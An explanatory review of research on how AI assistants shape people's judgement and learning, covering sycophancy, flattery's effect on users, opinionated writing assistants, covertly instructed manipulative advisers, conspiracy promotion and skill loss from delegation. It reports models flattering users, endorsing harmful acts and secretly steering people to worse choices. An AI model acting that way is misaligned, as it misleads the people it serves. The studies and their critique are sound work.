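People seem to prefer answers that agree with them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons of model answers and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and were about 13% more inclined to come back for advice. The researchers infer that both training and commercial incentives favour sycophancy, though they tested neither directly.

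### How often models take the user's side

Cheng's team gave eleven models 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts (such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They used only posts in which the forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Another model then judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

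The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes. In one, the poster had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply, according to The Decoder, explained that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The 47% endorsement rate for harmful acts counts only answers that clearly took a position. For the typical model, that was 1,432 of 6,560 answers, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful act in ten. The widely quoted result that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans" probably means 49 percentage points, since that matches the average of the three results (48, 51 and 47). If so, people endorsed the action in 39% of the requests for advice and the models in about 87%.

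The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, so these rates may not describe the models of late 2026. Sycophancy can also change quickly. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after complaints that it had made the chatbot dangerously sycophantic. Developers now write rules against flattery, which are discussed in the section on the form of AI help.

The Reddit figure does show that a sycophantic model's agreement is weak evidence that the user is in the right. Suppose a model sides with 90% of people who are in the right and 51% of those in the wrong. Someone who thinks she is 50% likely to be in the right should raise that estimate to only 64% if the model agrees with her, but lower it to 17% if the model disagrees. If she wrongly assumes that the model sides with just 10% of people in the wrong, she will take its agreement to mean that she is 90% likely to be in the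 right.

### What flattery does to judgement

Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o's response had not, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat, with a model that either validated or questioned what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a seven-point scale, after flattery than after criticism.

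| | Imagined dispute, varying the tone | Imagined dispute, varying the supposed source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. A warm, chatty tone made no detectable difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a human. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their perspective, yet participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

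The experiments had no neutral reply to compare with, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than from flattery making them surer. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* makes this more plausible. There, conversations in which an AI tried to weaken people's political views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen their views had no detectable effect. But people may hold political views too firmly for encouragement to add much, whereas someone replaying a quarrel is often in doubt. Either way, someone who wants to test a belief and gets a flattering reply ends up more certain than an honest reply would have left her.

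### Breakthroughs that were not real

Over a long conversation, flattery can build on itself. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), a post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, addresses people who believe they have made a major discovery with a model's help. It lists typical signs: the conversation is long or the model remembers earlier ones, the user has never published in the field, and the theory combines several fields using words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence". The model may also have told the user that he isn't crazy, or even that his doubts show the theory is valid.

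Suppose a retired engineer asks a model whether traffic jams form the way crystals do. The model calls this an intriguing analogy. He asks for equations and gets some. By the thirtieth exchange the theory has a name, "recursive flow coherence", and he is writing to physicists. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so earlier enthusiasm makes further enthusiasm more likely. The later replies mostly repeat the first assessment, even though he feels as though the theory has passed thirty reviews.

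His theory is a rather extreme example of an unintegrated idea. He can't restate it without its special vocabulary, rebuild the equations, or say which observation would refute them. But because the original analogy was his, he feels he understands the rest.

The post recommends three checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. Give a description of the project to a strong model in a fresh account, or at least with memory and personalisation off, and decide beforehand how much weight its answer should have. The suggested prompt asks whether the work is valid and novel, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether this looks like real research or a case of someone being fooled. It also asks the model to keep several hypotheses in mind and give each a probability.
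2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that could prove it false, register the prediction publicly, and run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest account possible, link to the evidence, and politely ask other people for feedback.

The prompt omits that the work is the user's, because models tend to validate work that users present as their own. The post also advises against taking a critical verdict back to the original chat, where the model will probably explain it away. The model in the new chat can also start explaining away the criticism if users argue with it for long enough.

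The first check may push the model towards a harsh verdict, because its prompt mentions people who have been fooled. The engineer could test this by using the same prompt on a sound but obscure paper. If the model rejects that too, its rejection of his theory is weak evidence that the theory is wrong.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected to the second check because scientists often do good work without a hypothesis or an experiment, for example when they build equipment or explain existing results. He would rather ask whether the person knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. The post's author mostly agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would seize on any exception. Steiner's standard seems to describe a contribution better, but it is harder to apply to oneself. Someone who doesn't know a field will have trouble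 judging how much he is missing, but he would find it difficult to overlook a failed prediction.

AI systems have since produced real breakthroughs, so a model's involvement is an even weaker reason to dismiss an idea than it was in 2025. The post had already said that ideas should be judged by their content. The spanning-tree researchers also got their main ideas from a model, but unlike the engineer, they could verify the argument themselves.

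### Suggestions that shift opinions

A model can also change people's views while they believe it is only helping with the wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant ran on a 2022 version of GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

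People who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect on the writing was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes, so haste explains only part of it. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

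Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed. Participants took the survey soon after writing, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with 2,582 people and topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), they found that slanted suggestions changed attitudes more than similar arguments shown as ordinary text did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after, didn't help. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people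 who accepted none of the suggestions, so copying can't fully explain it. A short lesson may work better than a warning, at least against political persuasion, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation for the shift. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's session with an opinionated GPT-3 assistant, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what to say, so they judged whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of searching their memory for a point of their own. Topics that the assistant raised tended to turn up in the finished text, even after the researchers allowed for sentences that writers had accepted directly. Writers felt in full control because they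 could always edit the text, but they had less chance to find out what they would have written about otherwise.

These assistants argued for one side much more consistently than an ordinary model would. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested a subtler form of influence on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option.

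The experts went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Experts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent leaned the other way, so having an opinion beforehand gave only limited protection. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so these choices were not necessarily mistakes. But if every analyst in a field uses an agent with the same lean, their studies will agree for a reason unrelated to the data.

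People can also find an AI adviser helpful when it steers them toward a worse choice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people consult AI advisers about purchases or personal troubles, and secretly instructed some of the advisers to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that this raised the odds of preferring a worse option five to eight times. Yet on personal troubles, 86.5% of people called the plain version of the manipulative adviser helpful, compared with 87.2% for the honest one.

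### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested, with 3,160 people, whether a chatbot that pushed a view for weeks would change many minds. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

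Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar view from the lack of visible effects in real politics, even though any campaign could use the technology.

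The result fits with the writing experiments if people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The average would be 0.034 if about one person in eleven had a conversation as persuasive as the open one and nobody else changed their views. Jakesch and Williams-Ceci made everyone write about the topic, and the assistant offered its view at each pause. So the eight-week study is reassuring about opinions that people rarely bring up, but much less so about the effect of a model's lean on subjects they ask about every day.

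Someone who uses a model to test a belief has chosen the subject and asked for arguments, which puts her closer to the group whose views shifted by 21 points. A good argument ought to change her mind, so a large shift isn't bad in itself, but she needs to know whether a bad argument would have shifted her views as much.

### Whether asking for the other side is enough

Asking a model to argue the opposite case stops it from simply flattering the user with agreement, but its arguments can be persuasive whether or not the conclusion is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with one of several leading models, which argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found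 no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that argued against them.

In the same experiments, telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the change in people's beliefs. GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, almost always refused to promote them, so the choice of model matters too. A user who wants the other side can therefore ask for the best case that the evidence supports, and then for a reply to it.

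She may still find that case hard to judge, because a model can produce claims faster than she can check them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mostly because they supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If she asked for the single strongest objection instead of ten, she would remove some of this advantage and have one objection she could check.

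People also argue back less than they should. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. This is nearly the reverse of Nemeth's finding that a devil's advocate leads people to defend their own view. But exercise times matter little to most people, and someone who has worked on a plan for three weeks may well defend it, as Nemeth's participants defended their views.

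The parent can check for flattery more directly by opening two fresh chats with the same facts, saying in one that she supports the closure and in the other that she opposes it. If the model agrees with her both times, its agreement is not evidence for either side. If it gives the same verdict both times, she has less reason to suspect flattery, but the model could still favour one side whatever view she states. A second model might have the same bias, since different models often give similar answers. To check the verdict, she needs evidence from outside the chat, such as a week's traffic count from a trial closure or an hour's conversation with a neighbour who thinks the plan is a mistake.

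## What people know and can do without the AI afterwards

Suppose that six months after the parent's letter, the council considers closing a second street, near another school, and asks her to speak at a meeting. She has a car count for that street but no model to consult. She needs knowledge, such as who has the power to close a road and what happened in towns that tried it, and the skill to work out from the new count where the cars would go. The first time, she got both from the model. To find out how much knowledge and skill people keep after using an AI, researchers test them without it.

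### Learning about a topic from a summary

A search engine gives people a list of pages to open, compare and combine. A model does most of that work and returns a single text. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested the effect of this difference in seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most of the experiments, participants spent as long as they liked researching a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, with either Google or a version of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier. They then wrote advice for a friend.

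Hedrih (2026) reports in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* that people who learned from AI summaries spent less time on the research and put less thought into their advice than people who used web search. Their advice was also shorter and more similar from person to person. Readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found the advice less informative and were less inclined to follow it.

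In one experiment, Melumad and Yun gave all 1,979 participants the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Those who read the summary still wrote poorer advice, which suggests the problem isn't simply that ChatGPT gives people less information. Adding links to the summaries didn't help much. In an experiment with about 800 people that included a version of ChatGPT with links to its sources, only about one in four clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Writing for ScienceAlert, Melumad explains the results by the "friction" of a web search, which forces people to interpret and combine sources themselves.

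Advice to an imaginary friend is an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone may know more than she writes down, especially when her pay doesn't depend on the advice. People also decided when to stop, so the results reflect both how fast they learned and how long they spent. A person who learns most of what she needs about tomatoes in half the time may have made a sensible choice.

Participants who used summaries reported learning fewer new things, so they don't seem to have had the inflated sense of understanding seen in other experiments.

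### When everyone studies for the same time

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) report an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. In spring 2025, the students had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it. They all had an introductory text and access to the web. About half, chosen at random, could also use AI, which nearly always meant ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. All the students then took a test without any help. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again unaided. To give them a reason to learn, the researchers awarded tickets in a cash lottery for correct answers and good essays.

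| | Average without AI | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% correct | +7.2 points |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | +3.9 points |
| Essay written while studying | 5.50 out of 10 | +0.45 |
| Essay a week later | 4.47 out of 10 | +0.33 |

The gain was 0.28 standard deviations on the first test and 0.21 a week later. The later result is less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Some of the first gain may come from cheating. Students with access to AI broke the rules of that test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later. The essay results are the least settled, because Contractor and Reyes reported in a July version of the paper that essay quality changed little.

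Students most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Those with access to it spent slightly less of their time writing and slightly more reading and searching, so besides explaining the material, ChatGPT may have freed time to learn it. But 9% of those who used it had it do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, the same students scored slightly below the students without AI on both the essay and the test.

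That 9% is about six people. The fall in their essay scores shows little more than that ChatGPT had written much of the first essay, and their low test scores could easily be chance. The 61% who used ChatGPT only to help them understand or improve their own work were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead on the test a week later, though that result is uncertain too.

Students with access to AI rated their own knowledge no higher than students without it did. A week later, they guessed that AI had added 3.0 percentage points to their test scores, close to the 3.9 that Contractor and Reyes estimated. Students who had worked without AI thought it would have added 25.5 points.

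The Middlebury results are consistent with Melumad and Yun's if a model helps people learn faster but also makes them willing to stop sooner. The people researching gardens could stop whenever they liked, while the Middlebury students had little else to do for 35 minutes and could win money by learning. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result may not apply to ordinary coursework, where many students probably use AI to save time.

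### What the summaries contain

Learning from a summary also depends on whether it is accurate, and accuracy tests lag behind the tools. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* cites a study in which specialised legal research tools from 2024 gave false information or misdescribed a real source in 17% to 33% of their answers.

Summaries also leave things out. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* compared models' answers to background questions with the answers in published reviews of medical evidence. The average score was 2.86 on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (good match). The models' answers were easier to read and offered more general background, while the published ones were more relevant and nuanced. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists similarly criticized an AI-written review for restating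 well-known theories about why training one arm strengthens the other, without connecting them to the number or quality of the studies found.

The medical comparison is dated, since only one of its models could produce scientific citations at all, and current assistants routinely search the web and link to what they find. Today's tools are very likely more accurate, but these studies can't show by how much. A fluent paragraph saying that closures tend to reduce traffic, without mentioning the places where they didn't, is probably a bigger concern for the parent than an invented town.

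Weak evidence so far suggests that AI tools broaden what scientists read, rather than directing everyone to the same few sources. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), whose study AIChE describes, looked at scientific preprints posted up to 2024 and estimated from the wording of the abstracts which ones a language model had helped to write. Those papers cited a wider variety of work, including more books. But the researchers could not tell whether the citations were appropriate, and citing a book doesn't show that the author read it. Scientists who took up the models early may also have had broader interests to begin with.

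In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) analyzed web users' browsing records from 2019 to 2024 and found that people spread their visits over more sites after consulting a language model than after a search. In an earlier draft, Gholami and colleagues reported that browsing widened when people combined a model with a search engine, while people who used only the model explored less. The result for people who used only the model fits with how few of Melumad and Yun's participants clicked on a link.

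The collective narrowing that Messeri and Crockett fear could still happen. If models recommend the same fifty papers to everyone in a field, each scientist could read more widely than before while scientists in the field collectively read fewer different papers.

### Practice that the AI does instead

People can learn a fact by reading it, but they learn most skills by practising, and a model can do the work they would have practised on. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this in three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

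In the first experiment, people worked through twelve fraction problems, ranging from 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step problems. About half had a chat panel running GPT-5, a 2025 model. The model already had the solution to each problem, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The session took about 13 minutes. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment repeated this with better controls, and the third used reading-comprehension questions.

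The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably much too large. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People working alone had to solve those problems themselves, but people with GPT-5 could pass by copying. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. The group without AI therefore lost its weakest members, while the group with AI kept them. If everyone who was dropped had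 scored zero on the last three problems, the gap would disappear, with both full groups solving about 55%. That is an extreme assumption, but people who can't solve three of twelve fraction problems probably wouldn't have scored much above zero.

Liu and colleagues pointed out this problem and fixed it in the second experiment by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared. They dropped only participants who failed all three or missed the attention check, which removed 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap shrank to six points but is unlikely to be due to chance. It was about the same among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%).

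The evidence that people gave up more often after using AI is weaker. In the second fraction experiment, the better of the two, people who had used GPT-5 skipped 10% of the problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. That experiment therefore supports the claim that people performed worse after using AI, but not that they became less persistent. The reading experiment supports both claims, though it had only 168 people after exclusions.

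The lower scores have two plausible explanations, and each seems to suit a different task. With fractions, the people without AI had more practice. They also saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while people copying right answers rarely made mistakes and so rarely saw the solutions. One of the three final problems had already appeared in the practice set. Practice is a less likely explanation for the reading scores, because five questions can hardly teach anyone to read better. People may simply have tried less hard once the help had gone, and they lost no money by doing so. Liu and colleagues suggest that after people watch AI finish a task in seconds, doing the same task themselves feels like more effort.

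Neither explanation means that people lost an ability. Ten minutes with a chatbot can't erase what someone knows about fractions, but it can take up time in which she would have got better at them.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, the people who had been given GPT-5 reported how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had access to AI (77%). These results are consistent with the idea that asking for hints avoids the harm, but they don't establish it.

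But people chose how to use GPT-5, and those who ask for hints may differ from those who ask for answers. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it, solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the group without access. Having a chatbot they didn't use can't have taught them more about fractions, so they were presumably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The people who asked for hints may have been too. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, but problems that easy would miss most differences in skill and are a poor measure of willingness to struggle.

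Better evidence comes from experiments that steer some learners, chosen at random, away from ready-made answers. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores.

### Students and consultants

The best known of the six studies took place in Turkish high schools. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics, some with GPT-4 (a 2023 model) and others without AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more of the practice problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The harm almost disappeared with a version that gave hints instead of answers.

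The 17% loss is relative to a low average exam score. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, which by their figures is about five percentage points on the exam. That is still a poor result after an hour of practice. A teacher who looked only at students' work on the practice problems would have thought that GPT-4 was helping.

Adults can produce much better work with AI and still learn nothing detectable from it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 management consultants data-science tasks outside their expertise. One group had GPT-4 and a short training session on ChatGPT. The other had training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar public resources. On scores benchmarked against professional data scientists, the consultants with ChatGPT beat the others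 by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they showed no sign of having learned more than the others.

They also became worse than the others at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve. People who had just succeeded with ChatGPT overestimated it, which could affect how well they choose which answers to check. This is probably the closest any of these trials comes to showing that relying on AI makes people worse at supervising it, though it measured what people believed about the tool after a few hours, not their skill at finding errors.

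*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a trial with 2,379 students at an American university in autumn 2025. The trial found that access to a tutor based on GPT-4o lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

### What brain recordings add

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays. One group used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a second used a search engine, and the third used neither. Activity in different parts of the brain was least coordinated in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

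The recordings suggest that people who write with ChatGPT do less of the mental work of writing, and their failure to quote the text suggests that they don't take in much of it. Many news reports treated these findings as evidence that chatbots damage the brain. But weaker coordination would be expected in anyone doing less mental work, including someone who adds up a bill with a calculator, and it doesn't show that the person has lost an ability.

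The claim that the effect lasts depends on a fourth session, and only 18 people returned for it. Nine of them had always used ChatGPT and now wrote without it. Their brain activity was less coordinated than that of people who had written unaided from the start, but those people had already practised writing unaided in three earlier sessions, which could explain the difference. With nine people in a group, a few people with unusual brain activity could also explain it.

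### Why some studies find gains and others losses

On average, the experiments suggest gains. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 trials that compared students who had AI with students who had none, then tested both groups unaided, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (range of uncertainty 0.08 to 0.29). Reviews of medical and nursing education also found average gains, but the average may be a poor guide to what happens in any one setting. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* found that learning aids based on language models raised knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations on average, but the estimated effect in a new setting ranges from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. So it's more useful to ask what the trials with gains have in common.

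The most important difference may be whether the AI does what people later have to do alone. At Middlebury, ChatGPT could do some of the writing, but the test covered facts that students still had to read and remember. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 did the kind of calculation that people later had to do alone on the test. The same chatbot could therefore help someone learn about a subject but keep her from learning a skill. The consultants fit this explanation less well, since they also gained no detectable knowledge. But they were trying to finish a task and had no particular reason to remember how they did it.

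What people do with the time they save also matters. The best evidence comes from China, where Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils for 30 months. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* reports that using AI raised pupils' homework scores by 18% and cut their homework time by about a third, while their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. According to Contractor and Reyes, the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as much time on homework as their classmates did equally well in exams.

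The study was not randomised, so pupils who rushed their homework may have been losing interest in school anyway. aiX Weekly's *AI in Higher Education* (2026) says the researchers attribute about 80% of the decline to pupils who outsourced their homework, but advises readers to confirm that figure before citing it.

The participants' motives also differed between the studies. The Middlebury students were competing for prizes and knew a test was coming, whereas Liu and colleagues paid people the same amount regardless of their answers. Outside a laboratory, people often have good reasons to want only the finished product. The parent wanted a safer road, and she had no reason to learn how to predict traffic until the council invited her back.

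At the second meeting, she will probably remember who can close a road, if she read the model's explanation with some care. She is less likely to be able to redo the traffic calculation herself. The arithmetic is simple, but the hard part is seeing that through-drivers and school families must be counted separately, and the model did that for her.

### From ten minutes to several years

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, but people have been using chatbots for years. *The calculator analogy*, a philosophical paper on using language models well, notes that no studies have yet measured their long-term effects on learning. Those effects can't be estimated by multiplying the short-term ones, because if missing out on eleven fraction problems lowers someone's score by six points, missing out on a thousand won't lower it by more than five hundred.

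Small effects could build up if each use makes the next more tempting. Liu and colleagues fear this, because someone who always gets answers in seconds may come to find ordinary effort unpleasant and never discover what she could do alone. Effects could also fade. People who do badly in an exam may change how they study, and someone who misses a chance to practise a skill can still practise it later. The fraction experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so we can't tell from the results whether the effects build up or fade.

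The longer studies disagree, much as the short ones do. In the Chinese data, the pupils who lost most had apparently used AI to finish sooner. Another study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), found that students changed how they handled mathematics problems that are easy to hand to AI. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that these changes grew steadily over nearly three years but disappeared when someone supervised the students. This suggests a habit that spread but can be reversed, at least under supervision. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their weekly mathematics lessons. After eight weeks, their pupils scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unaided test. A semester-long experiment described in rojasc's *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* found no significant difference in exam results,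 but with 57 students it could have missed a fairly large one.

Better models don't make these results obsolete the way they do tests of accuracy. GPT-5 had the correct answer to every fraction problem, so a stronger model could not have been more helpful, and people still learned less. If anything, more reliable models should make delegation more attractive, because users will see fewer mistakes that might prompt them to do the work themselves. Better models may also make unaided skill less necessary. Few people need to add fractions by hand, and a missing skill matters most when someone has to check the AI's work or learn something that builds on that skill.

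All these studies concern people who were still learning. Doctors sometimes call the danger for them "never-skilling", as opposed to the deskilling of someone who already knows the job. There is much less evidence about deskilling, and the best-known example doesn't involve a language model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The researchers compared different patients at different times, so something else may have changed as well. But these doctors had each done thousands of colonoscopies, and the fall appeared within about three months.

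## How the order and form of AI help change its effect

How AI affects people's thinking probably depends on how they use it, but that isn't much help without knowing which uses do better. In several experiments, groups used the same model at different points in a task, in different roles or under different rules, so a better model can't explain why some groups did better than others.

### Access at the start or at the end

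In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people in the United States faced a decision similar to the one the parent wants from her council. Each played a council member in a town whose water a company had contaminated. The company offered to deal with the problem if the town dropped its lawsuits. Participants received seven documents of mixed quality, including an official brochure on the chemical, a campaign group's pamphlet, and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. They had 10 or 30 minutes to read the documents and write an essay justifying their decision.

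Some participants could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout, and some not at all. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had all seven documents. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

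| | Chatbot early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall out of 7, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Recall out of 7, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

When people had ten minutes to write, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late. The late group had it for little more than three minutes, and 38% of them barely used it. When people had thirty minutes, the late group scored higher. The individual gaps between the thirty-minute scores aren't statistically clear, but the reversal between the two time limits is. The extra twenty minutes raised scores by 3.9 points for people who got the chatbot late and 3.0 for those who never had it, but only 1.2 for those who had it throughout and 0.7 for those who had it early.

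The loss of recall is clearer. Among people given thirty minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered about a third less than those without it. But the groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so people probably didn't notice the effect of the timing.

In thirty minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its replies, but their essays contained only 4.4. Few of them pasted in its text, and they most often used it to check or clarify something. But they went back to fewer documents while writing (2.4, compared with 3.6 for people without a chatbot), and in the extra time they found almost no arguments that the chatbot hadn't already given them. Zhi and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's first replies fixed people's sense of what mattered. If so, even asking a model for a quick overview can narrow what someone considers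 afterwards.

Late access also made essays less one-sided. Judging from the averages, people who worked alone for thirty minutes wrote about 4.8 arguments for one side and 0.4 for the other, while people who got the chatbot late wrote about 4.3 and 0.9. One participant had written about the dangers of the chemical, then asked the chatbot whether to take the offer, and added that accepting it would bring quick money and end the litigation. But the addition closely follows the chatbot's wording, and the essay never weighs the money against the danger. Some of the balance in these essays may therefore come from the chatbot rather than the writer's own thinking.

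The scoring rewards finding and citing arguments, and doesn't measure whether people decided wisely. A current model would probably give a better summary in ten minutes than GPT-4o did. That should increase the advantage of early access for people in a hurry, but it wouldn't make people with more time open the documents.

### Answering before asking

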